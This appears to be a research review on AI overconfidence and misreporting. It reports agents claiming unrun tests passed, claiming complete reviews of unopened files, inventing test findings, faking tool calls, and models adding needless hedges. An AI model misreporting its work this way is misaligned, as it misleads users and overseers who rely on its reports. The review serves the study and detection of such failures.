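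Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of the academic responses were cautious, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of the practical ones. When the practical prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only 1 of the 200 responses was cautious. The published ranges imply that at least 22 of the other 40 practical responses were cautious, so the request to recommend or justify something, rather than the business setting alone, seems to remove caution.

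Okumura then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", and 71.4% to 100% of the responses became cautious. The models could evidently identify the problem, although Okumura's follow-up question nearly told them what it was. A response could also fail the test without claiming a cause, just by not proposing a further check. Because no scenario had strong causal evidence, the experiment can't show whether the models would have been equally cautious about a well-established cause.

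### How rewriting changes certainty

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning of the original. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether language models' paraphrases also keep its level of certainty. They gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, to paraphrase or to rewrite as *New York Times* news, and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, to paraphrase or to simplify for patients. The models were GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

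If c(x) is the certainty that a text expresses, the change for each pair is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source),

and *certainty distortion* is the share of pairs in which δ isn't zero. The researchers didn't score c directly. They had GPT-5.4 mini compare each pair without knowing which text was the original, and asked twice with the order reversed. If the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions, the pair counted as a tie. To validate the method, 129 people judged 240 pairs. They agreed with each other only weakly, and the model matched their average judgment better than a typical participant did (a correlation of 0.47, against 0.34).

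Average distortion ranged from 30.0% for GPT-5.4 nano to 49.4% for Llama. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For example, one X-ray report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen's paraphrase presented it as the definite explanation. On the X-ray sentences, however, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three of the companies on two of the tasks. This table splits their published figures into the percentages of rewrites that raised and lowered certainty.

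| Model | News, raised | News, lowered | X-ray paraphrase, raised | X-ray paraphrase, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

When writing news, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, but it did the reverse with X-ray reports. The direction of the error therefore depends on the task as well as the model. News conventions probably explain some of the distortion, since human-written news stories about the same findings differed from the source in 23.9% of cases. The models' rates were far higher, though the human writers were doing a different task.

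Repeated rewriting can inflate certainty further. When models paraphrased their own output five times, most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first round, but certainty in X-ray reports kept rising in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of X-ray report sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty stayed roughly flat for all the models.

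Telling models to preserve meaning and certainty and to avoid unsupported content helped only partly, reducing distortion from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting and from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrasing. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the average bias nearly vanished, but about four in ten sentences were still distorted. Using the least random output setting reduced overgeneralization in Peters and Chin-Yee's study but increased distortion in Belem and colleagues' study, mostly by raising certainty.

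### Hedging what the evidence supports

The opposite error is to present an established finding as doubtful, as in "Smoking may be linked to lung cancer". Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, studied a version of this error in academic editing. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise them to hold up under peer review. They counted a qualification as ungrounded if nothing in the paragraph supported it.

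The authors' own paragraphs about results contained 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. Claude Opus 5.5's rewrites contained 0.08, GPT-5.5's 0.47, and GPT-6 Astra's 1.30. GPT-6 Astra also weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%. The other models almost never retracted a claim in a single rewrite.

Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites of 58 claims against the full papers. The prompt for these rewrites had mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns. The students agreed that the model had changed 48 of the claims, and both judged 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. In one unnecessary change, the model wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification" of some summaries, although the paper's readability scores did establish it. The students also examined 60 qualifications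 added by three models, and both considered 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

Redundant qualifications can make a text harder to read. Four PhD students who read GPT-6 Astra's rewrites found the more defensive versions harder to follow and thought the authors sounded less certain. Two AI reviewers preferred the more defensive versions, and their overall scores fell by 0.82 points out of 10 when Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications. Using such scores to choose between drafts may therefore favour hedges that tell the reader nothing new.

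Some GPT models hedge too much, but this doesn't contradict the finding that most models inflate certainty. Liao and colleagues found the excess caution when the prompt asked the model to check or defend the claims. They found no extra qualifications when they asked models only to polish a paragraph, which is closer to the paraphrasing that Belem and colleagues studied. The excess caution also became clear only from GPT-5.5 onwards. The newest GPT model in the rewriting study was GPT-5.4, which already lowered certainty more often than it raised it in news writing.

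Either the task or the model version could explain the difference, and the data can't separate their effects. A direct test would ask the same recent models to paraphrase, summarize and defend the same sentences. It should also include prompts that ask for accuracy, which made most of the older models in the summary study generalize more but made GPT-6 Astra add qualifications.

### Questions that experts have left open

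Direct evidence on how models treat unresolved questions is limited. The closest test is *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025). Systematic reviews gather the studies on a question and weigh them together. The paper took 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that specializes in them, and gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion. The models had to answer that an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment, that the data were insufficient, or that the effect was uncertain.

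The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 60.4%. Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They tended to pick a more definite answer even though "uncertain effect" was on the list. The better models frequently confused it with "no difference". That mistake is serious because "we can't tell whether the drug works" and "the drug makes no difference" could lead a doctor to different decisions.

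Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies, partly because DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review and 41% of the time when none did. But DeepSeek V3 itself judged whether each study agreed, by answering the question from that study alone. A model that misreads the studies one at a time will probably also misread them together, so the gap could reflect misreading as well as a lack of scepticism.

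The test also measures which label a model chooses, not how it words its answer, so a model could choose "lower" and still explain that the evidence was weak. The answer key likewise uses "lower" for a treatment that "may reduce" an outcome. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models would perform.

Other tests bear on the question less directly. *UQ* (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions and had models attempt them. AI checkers passed answers to 144, and experts who examined 91 of those accepted only 10. The sample leaned towards wrong answers because they are easier to confirm. The test graded correctness and didn't record whether the models mentioned that the questions were open. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that models stayed highly confident and failed to abstain when clinical information was missing or ambiguous, but a question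 about one patient with missing details differs from one that medicine hasn't resolved.

A better test would mix open questions with settled ones in the same field and score the wording of free-form answers. Without the settled questions, a model could get full marks by calling everything controversial.

### Checking a claim against its source

When the source is at hand, a reader can check whether it has a "may" that the summary lacks, limits the result to certain people, doses or dates, or mentions contrary findings. The reader can also check whether the source reports a correlation or an experiment. An agent's report of its own work can be checked against the log in the same way.

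Software can make some of these comparisons, though its accuracy varies. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), models compared press releases with the abstracts they described. The models detected exaggeration most easily when the abstract reported a correlation, and had the most trouble when one text made a direct causal claim and the other an indirect one.

A source can also overstate its own findings. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open OpenAI model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, the model rated the claims in abstracts as stronger than those in discussion sections. The ratings come from one model and no human checked them, but they suggest that a summary could match an abstract perfectly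 and still be more certain than the full paper.

Even a clear mismatch doesn't show that the claim is false. If the drug in the invented trial does improve sleep, a summary that drops the "may" is right by luck. None of the studies of summaries and rewriting reports whether strengthened claims are wrong more often than faithful ones, so how well this sign predicts factual error is unknown. It does identify statements that the cited source can't support.

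A reader can tell much less from the wording without a source text to compare it with. "The drug improves sleep" could be based on one small trial or forty large ones, and a reader has to know the research to tell which. Certainty is also harder to measure with only one text. Belem and colleagues found that older software that scored texts one at a time gave nearly all of them high scores, leaving little room to distinguish moderate from strong certainty.

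There is no standard amount of hedging to compare a text with. Shao and Sourati (2025) found in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* that the uncertainty scientists express varies significantly by field, year and country. A sentence without a hedge may therefore be normal in one field and unusually bold in another.

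## Guesses and unfinished work reported as fact by agents

Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, often leave a record of what they did, which makes their claims about that work easier to check. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes a coding agent as reading files, writing scripts, running them and using the error messages to decide what to try next. When it finishes, a coding agent usually writes a report for the user, who may not have watched any of the work.

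The software that runs an agent can log every tool call and result, so anyone with the log can check whether the agent ran the tests it mentions.

### False, unsupported and overclaimed

Suppose a website keeps timing out and its owner asks an agent to fix it. The agent's report contains these three statements.

| Statement | In the log | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "The time limit was 30 seconds." | The agent opened the settings file, which gives 60 seconds | False claim |
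| "The slow database caused the timeouts." | The agent never tested the database | Unsupported claim |
| "All tests pass." | The agent never ran a test | Overclaim |

The last two statements could still turn out to be true, and an agent can fail at a task and report the failure accurately. Whether an agent describes its work honestly is therefore a separate question from whether the work is good.

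### Guesses in Anthropic's own sessions

In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a system card (a document on a model's tests and known weaknesses) for Claude Mythos 5. Section 2.3.3 describes how Claude searched 886 day-to-day internal uses of a nearly final version for mistakes. One prompt asked for problems that were unambiguous and looked fixable, and another asked for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then grouped similar problems. One group had 41 cases of unverified guesses stated as fact, and another had 16 cases of work wrongly reported as done or verified.

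In one of the 41 cases, a user had just launched a change to a live system and asked Claude to watch for trouble. Claude reported "no error signal at all", but it had searched for only one type of error while about 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. In one of the 16 cases, Claude told a user that a rebuilt workflow was "verified end-to-end", though its checks had never run the workflow. The user ran it immediately and it failed.

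Another example is one of three cases in which Claude invented details it had never observed. A user was looking for bugs in a new credential vault, and Claude was helping write up the findings. One question was what would happen if two vaults attached to the same agent held tokens with the same name. Claude created a test session to find out but did nothing in it. It still described the choice of token in the test report as "indeterminate" and warned that one customer's requests could run with another customer's credentials.

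When the user asked whether there was any proof, Claude looked up the session and found that it contained no events. Claude then wrote that its wording had implied "we observed nondeterminism", when the truth was "we never looked". Claude's explanation of its wording adds little to the evidence of the empty session, because a model can write a confession as fluently as it wrote the original claim.

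Using a word list, a researcher could easily mistake the original sentence for a hedge, because "indeterminate" resembles "unclear", which some researchers count as one. But "Which token the system uses is indeterminate" reports a finding about the system, rather than admitting that Claude hadn't determined which token it uses. To support that finding, Claude could have put tokens with the same name in two vaults, started the agent several times and recorded which token it received each time. Anthropic doesn't report what a real test found, so the claim may be true. But Claude had no support for it when writing it, and also overclaimed by presenting it as a test result.

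The counts of 41 and 16 don't show how often Claude's confident statements were wrong. That would require counting all the confident statements in the 886 sessions, including the correct ones, but Anthropic counted only problems. Forty-one bad statements would be 8% of 500 but 0.4% of 10,000. The search may also have missed many lucky guesses, because nothing went wrong afterwards to draw attention to them.

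Anthropic's *System Card* for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), lists stating easily checked guesses as fact and exaggerating how complete work is among the main problems in internal use, but gives no counts. In a separate automated audit, the model was less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim that it had completed a task. The two findings are consistent if these problems have become less frequent but are still common.

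### Reviews of files that agents never opened

Anthropic's sessions had no answer key because they were ordinary work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench, a test that has one. They gave agents based on 12 models five reviewing jobs: a security audit, a check of an infrastructure configuration, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a review of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next weeks of work. Each job involved 100 to 519 files, with one to four planted defects among them, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

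The prompts required the agents to explain how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to exaggerate. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

A file counted as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even under this generous rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the report from each of these runs with the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent had disclosed the gap.

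| Type of run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Incomplete, but claimed to be complete | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 213 | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete review misleading if the agent claimed to have finished it or didn't mention the gap. By that definition, 622 of the 774 incomplete reviews (80.4%) were misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

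Some of the false claims were much further from the truth than others. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported reading all 240 in full. It found none of the three planted errors. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the payments service but wrote that it had read them all. It found three of the four defects and missed the fourth, which was in a file it hadn't opened.

An agent can also mislead with true statements. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had looked inside only 136 of them. A search for explicit false claims would miss reports like this one. It would work particularly badly on Grok-4.6, which made a false claim in 10% of its incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 66%.

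These percentages don't describe agents' work in general. The researchers designed the jobs to require thorough reading, partly because simpler jobs didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 91% of the incomplete reviews, but this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

### What the false claim adds

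Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%). But the two groups also differ in how much they read, and an agent is very unlikely to report a defect in a file it never opened.

Comparing incomplete reviews with each other removes some of that difference. False claims of completeness accompanied 720 of the 1,360 defects that these reviews missed (52.9%) and 517 of the 1,005 that they found (51.4%). As a warning that a defect had gone unreported, the claim therefore has an AUROC of only 0.51:

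0.5 + (0.529 − 0.514) / 2 ≈ 0.51.

What the agent read matters far more. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to recognize it had appeared in the tools' output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. With the totals in the table, those rates imply an AUROC of about 0.89 for unread evidence as a warning. An ordinary user couldn't apply this warning directly without knowing where the defects are, but could check which files the agent opened.

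Differences in how much evidence the agents read could explain the whole gap between the miss rates of 58.2% and 32.4%. Agents in both groups might have reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read and 1.8% of the rest. The published miss rates would then follow if agents that made false claims had read the evidence for 49% of the defects and agents that touched every file had read it for 81%. Smyth and colleagues don't compare runs that read the same amount, so their results don't show whether a false claim predicts missed defects any better than the amount of reading alone.

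An experiment with six of the models also suggests that agents find more defects when they read more. In half of 1,200 runs, the researchers told agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents (helper agents that report back), and in the other half they told agents to work alone. Agents told to delegate read 87.3% of the lines and found 69.6% of the defects, compared with 67.0% and 49.9% for agents told to work alone. However, their incomplete reviews were more often misleading (93.8% compared with 80.7%).

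A user without the log can't tell a false claim of completeness from a true one. Even if every agent that touched all the files claimed completeness, 409 of the 775 claims (53%) would be false. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so a user can infer almost nothing from the claim about how much an agent read.

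An admitted gap is a somewhat better warning. When an agent admitted one, its review missed 77% of the defects, compared with 45% for all other reviews. The AUROC is still only about 0.58, because agents rarely admit a gap. Hedges in ordinary answers have a similar AUROC, 0.57, for a similar reason. Part of the link between admissions and missed defects comes from the proofs job, where admissions were more common and the defects were harder to spot. An admission can still be very useful, because it shows the user where to look. For example, Claude Opus 5 named 113 unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

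The log can also show only that a model received a file, not how carefully the model checked it. In a side test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in corrected form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line.

Agents can also forge logs. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from one hacking incident. Anyone who relies on a log therefore needs one that the agent can't edit.

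### Reports from real programming work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary programming work instead of designed tests. They used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public projects. They call a claim *unfaithful* if it contradicts the agent's records or goes further than the records support. This definition covers false and unsupported claims as well as overclaims, so their rates aren't comparable with those from OverclaimBench.

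They first classified 339 claims that users had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository. Another told the user that a plug-in "should start normally". "Should" left some room for doubt, but the agent had tested the plug-in only with a stand-in for the real program, and the plug-in hung on the next attempt.

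Hedges can also disappear when one agent relays another's findings. In one project, a subagent suggested that an audio component might not be receiving any sound. The main agent then reported as fact that the component's output carried no audio, although nobody had isolated the component as the cause of the silence.

Because all these cases began with a complaint, they can't show how common the problem is. Yang and colleagues therefore took a separate random sample of sessions and checked 435 reports against the agents' earlier actions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those had two or more. A report with many claims is more likely to contain an unfaithful one, so the rate for individual claims is lower. The published detection scores imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims the researchers could settle were unfaithful (20.5%).

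The researchers then built a tool called FaithDetector to find such claims automatically. It uses GPT-6 Astra and works in three steps:

1. It reads the full report and picks out the claims that someone could check.
2. It compares each claim with the log of what the agent did before writing the report. A list of common faults guides the comparison, such as wrong quantities, results credited to the wrong version, exaggerated success and unproven causes.
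3. It labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the relevant evidence and its reasons.

FaithDetector doesn't see what happened after the report, such as a complaint from the user. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same report and log and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
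|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing unfaithful claims and one for recognizing faithful ones. FaithDetector scored 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on the more numerous faithful ones. The first score is more relevant to finding errors.

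One report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the reader moves down the page, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the mismatch and the simple question didn't. The report's confident tone would not have helped reveal the error, since an accurate description would probably have sounded just as sure.

FaithDetector can also be too strict about evidence. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file and had run successfully, so the researchers accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed.

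The comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector made the difference. A longer prompt without the list of faults might have done nearly as well. Two of the researchers also wrote and verified the answer key, so both the tool and the key reflect one team's idea of an unfaithful claim. FaithDetector's warnings would also be correct less often if unfaithful claims were rarer. If only 5% of claims were unfaithful, and the tool flagged faithful and unfaithful claims at the same rates as in the test, about 67% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 91% in the test.

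### False claims behind incorrect patches

An agent also makes claims in its reasoning trace that it leaves out of its report. For example, it may write that a function handles empty input and then build a fix on that assumption. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 attempts by four open-weight models at 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test based on real software projects. In each attempt, the agent had to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

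GPT-5.6 Luna extracted 76,537 checkable claims about the existing code, the task's requirements or how a fix would work. An agent based on the same model then checked each claim against the original code and its documentation, without knowing whether the attempt had succeeded. It judged 11.2% of the claims false. The researchers reviewed a sample of these and confirmed that 86.3% were false, so they estimate that at least 9.6% of all claims were false.

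Of the 212 attempts whose patches passed the tests, 205 (96.7%) contained at least one false claim, as did 186 of the 188 failed attempts (98.9%). The presence of a false claim has an AUROC of 0.51 for predicting failure. Finding one raises the estimated chance of failure from 47.0% to 47.6%.

Yet the researchers traced 127 of the 188 incorrect patches (67.6%) to at least one false claim. For each failed attempt, they worked out how to repair the patch and then searched the trace for false claims connected to its defects. They found 182 such claims. In one attempt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. Its reasoning raised the question of whether the tags were case-sensitive, but it wrote "Probably exact" and never checked. The program converted all tags to lower case, so an ordinary user could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED".

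To test these links, Wang and colleagues replayed each failed attempt up to the moment before submission, corrected one false claim and let the agent revise its patch. The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 of the 182 replays (89.0%), usually by changing only a few lines. The whole task passed after 21 of the corrections (11.5%). In the other replays, other defects remained or the tests didn't cover the behaviour the agent had fixed.

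False claims can cause most failures and still be almost useless for predicting them, if they are nearly as common in successes. Researchers test whether something causes failures by removing it and seeing whether the failures go away, but to test whether it predicts failure, they compare how often it occurs in failures and in successes. A moment of inattention may cause most car crashes, for example, but nearly every long drive includes one, so a lapse hardly helps predict a crash.

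Most false claims in the traces were similarly harmless. Sometimes the agent discovered its mistake. Qwen3.8, for example, made a wrong assumption about how some software compares version numbers and corrected it when its own test failed. In other cases, the patch didn't depend on the claim. Only about one in 26 of the false claims in failed attempts was directly linked to a defect.

Counting the false claims helps only a little more. Failed attempts contained an average of 25.2 false claims and successful ones 17.9, but mostly because failed attempts contained more claims of every kind. For each model, the share of claims that were false was only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher in failed attempts. Comparing the totals of different models would be misleading, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 60% more false claims than DeepSeek-V3.2 but solved more tasks (64 versus 43).

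The replays support a causal link, but they don't isolate it completely. A message that corrects a claim also directs the agent to the part of the patch it should recheck. The experiment had no comparison group in which the agent received a vague instruction to recheck the same code, and some agents might have found the defect that way too. The researchers searched only failed attempts for harmful claims, although they came across some in successful attempts whose defects the tests had missed.

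A useful detector would have to identify the few false claims that the patch depends on, which requires following each claim from the trace into the code. It would still miss 61 of the 188 failures, in which the researchers found no false claim linked to a defect. In one of those, Qwen3.6 miscounted the lines in a file it was adding, which cut off the end of the file.

### Agents' estimates of their own success

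Asking an agent how likely its work is to succeed would be much simpler than checking every claim. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with three models that newer ones have since replaced. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and a second agent based on the same model estimated the chance of success at different stages. It saw only the task and the existing code before the work began, and the finished patch afterwards.

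| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate for the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC for the finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The estimated success rates were two to three and a half times the true rates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it doesn't fix the poor discrimination between successes and failures (an AUROC of 0.58).

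All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before seeing the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch raises the reviewing agent's confidence. In one task, the agent's estimate of success was 45% beforehand because it doubted that anyone could find the right setting without outside documentation. The estimate rose to 82% after the agent saw the patch, which then failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance.

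In another version, the researchers told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate. Average estimates fell to about 61%, 62% and 47%. The ordinary reviewer gave one faulty patch an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. Estimates for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 fell more on bad patches than on good ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex they fell about equally on both, so looking for bugs lowered its confidence without making it better at recognizing failures.

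Doubts during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through a task and 17% three quarters of the way through, which was below the true success rate. The estimate fell slightly more on tasks the model went on to solve.

Reports of success can be even less informative than these percentages. Ivanov and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 handle orders, purchases and staff requests in business software. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. The software rejected badly formed commands but accepted ones that broke company rules, so the agent received no error message for those mistakes. In one task that required buying only from American suppliers, it chose suppliers with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database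 listed each supplier's country.

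## Why models sound more certain than they should

The agents that Ivanov and colleagues tested on business software reported success whether or not they had succeeded. Readers expect wording to be more informative than that, because a person who has doubts often lets them show. For a language model, this expectation rests on four premises:

1. The model has a usable internal estimate of whether its answer is right.
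2. Training lets the model's wording express that estimate.
3. The same words mean the same thing from one task to another.
4. Wording still reflects the estimate after developers make wording itself a target of training.

All four have to hold. A model could have an excellent internal estimate and still write every answer in the same flat tone.

### The estimate inside the model

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the real date is in autumn. Each reply on its own looked like a known fact, but the disagreement between them shows that the model had no settled answer.

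Pre-training tends to give models such an estimate because it penalizes misplaced confidence. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives one continuation 90% and the only alternative 10%, but the first turns up just 60% of the time. Its average penalty is

−0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.98,

and it would be only 0.67 if the model gave the first continuation 60%. Kalai and colleagues accordingly argue that miscalibration should be small in a *base model*, which has had pre-training and nothing else.

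Tests on exam questions support this. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense measured the probabilities that six open base models gave to the four answer letters in MMLU, and found calibration errors of 4.0 to 10.3 percentage points. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Detectors that read a model's internal activations find some of the same information.

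The estimate is much less usable on long tasks. In programming work, for example, Kaddour and colleagues found that agents were highly overconfident about finished patches and could barely tell the good ones from the bad.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine work this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply that contains invented facts.

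Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and a correct answer scores 1 while a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. The model's expected score is 0.3 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing would have the higher expected score even if the chance were 1%. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where students have an incentive to guess rather than leave an answer blank.

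They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

where p is the chance of being right. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For the model with a 30% chance, the scores are:

| Stated threshold | Points lost per error | Expected score if it answers | Score if it abstains |
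|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | 0 |

The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both can reliably answer the same 60 questions on a 100-question test and have a 30% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. One model declines to answer those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, so its expected score is 72 and it is likely to rank higher on a leaderboard. With one point off per error, the guessing model's expected score falls to 60 + 12 − 28 = 44, while the other model still scores 60. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess when errors carry no penalty, because a guess can still gain points whenever the search fails to find the answer.

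This argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but doesn't fully explain their tone. A grader who checks only the date will give "I think it was 1923" the same point as "It was 1923", so accuracy-only scoring doesn't reward a model for either dropping or keeping the hedge. The proposed penalty doesn't affect how sure an answer sounds either, only whether the model gives one. Developers can also resist the incentive to guess, since some leading models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, rarely guess.

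### Reward models that mark down doubt

Fine-tuning with human feedback offers a more direct explanation for the tone. Developers ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a *reward model* to predict those preferences, and train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns that preference.

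In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on four question sets covering trivia, school mathematics, exam subjects and mixed reasoning tasks. They gave each model the same answer in two forms, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In their view, a reward model that can do the task should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

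The reward models mostly reversed the last two. They usually preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Averaging the published percentages over the four sets gives these rates, before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues devised:

| Reward model | Preferred the plain wrong answer | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 66% | 54% |
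| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 95% | 40% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 87% | 36% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 74% | 30% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 95% | 40% |

Hedging could even make a right answer lose to a wrong one. Before the correction, a hedged right answer beat an unhedged wrong one only 44% of the time on average, compared with 66% afterward.

To make the correction, Fein and colleagues ran hedged and plain versions of the same answers through the reward model and averaged its internal activations for each version. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score:

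h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where h is the list of activations, p has length 1, and α sets how much to remove (all of it when α is 1).

A correction like this could simply make a reward model favour hedges everywhere. The published figures allow a rough check because they separate questions on which the reward model ranked the unhedged right answer above the wrong one from questions on which it didn't. Before the correction, the models preferred the hedged version of a right answer on 8% of the questions they had ranked correctly and 19% of those they hadn't. Afterwards, the figures were 35% and 60%. The AUROC for detecting misranked questions from a preference for the hedge rose from about 0.55 to about 0.63. The correction therefore improved discrimination somewhat, but it also made the models favour hedges much more often on questions they had ranked correctly. Their average accuracy on a general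 test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

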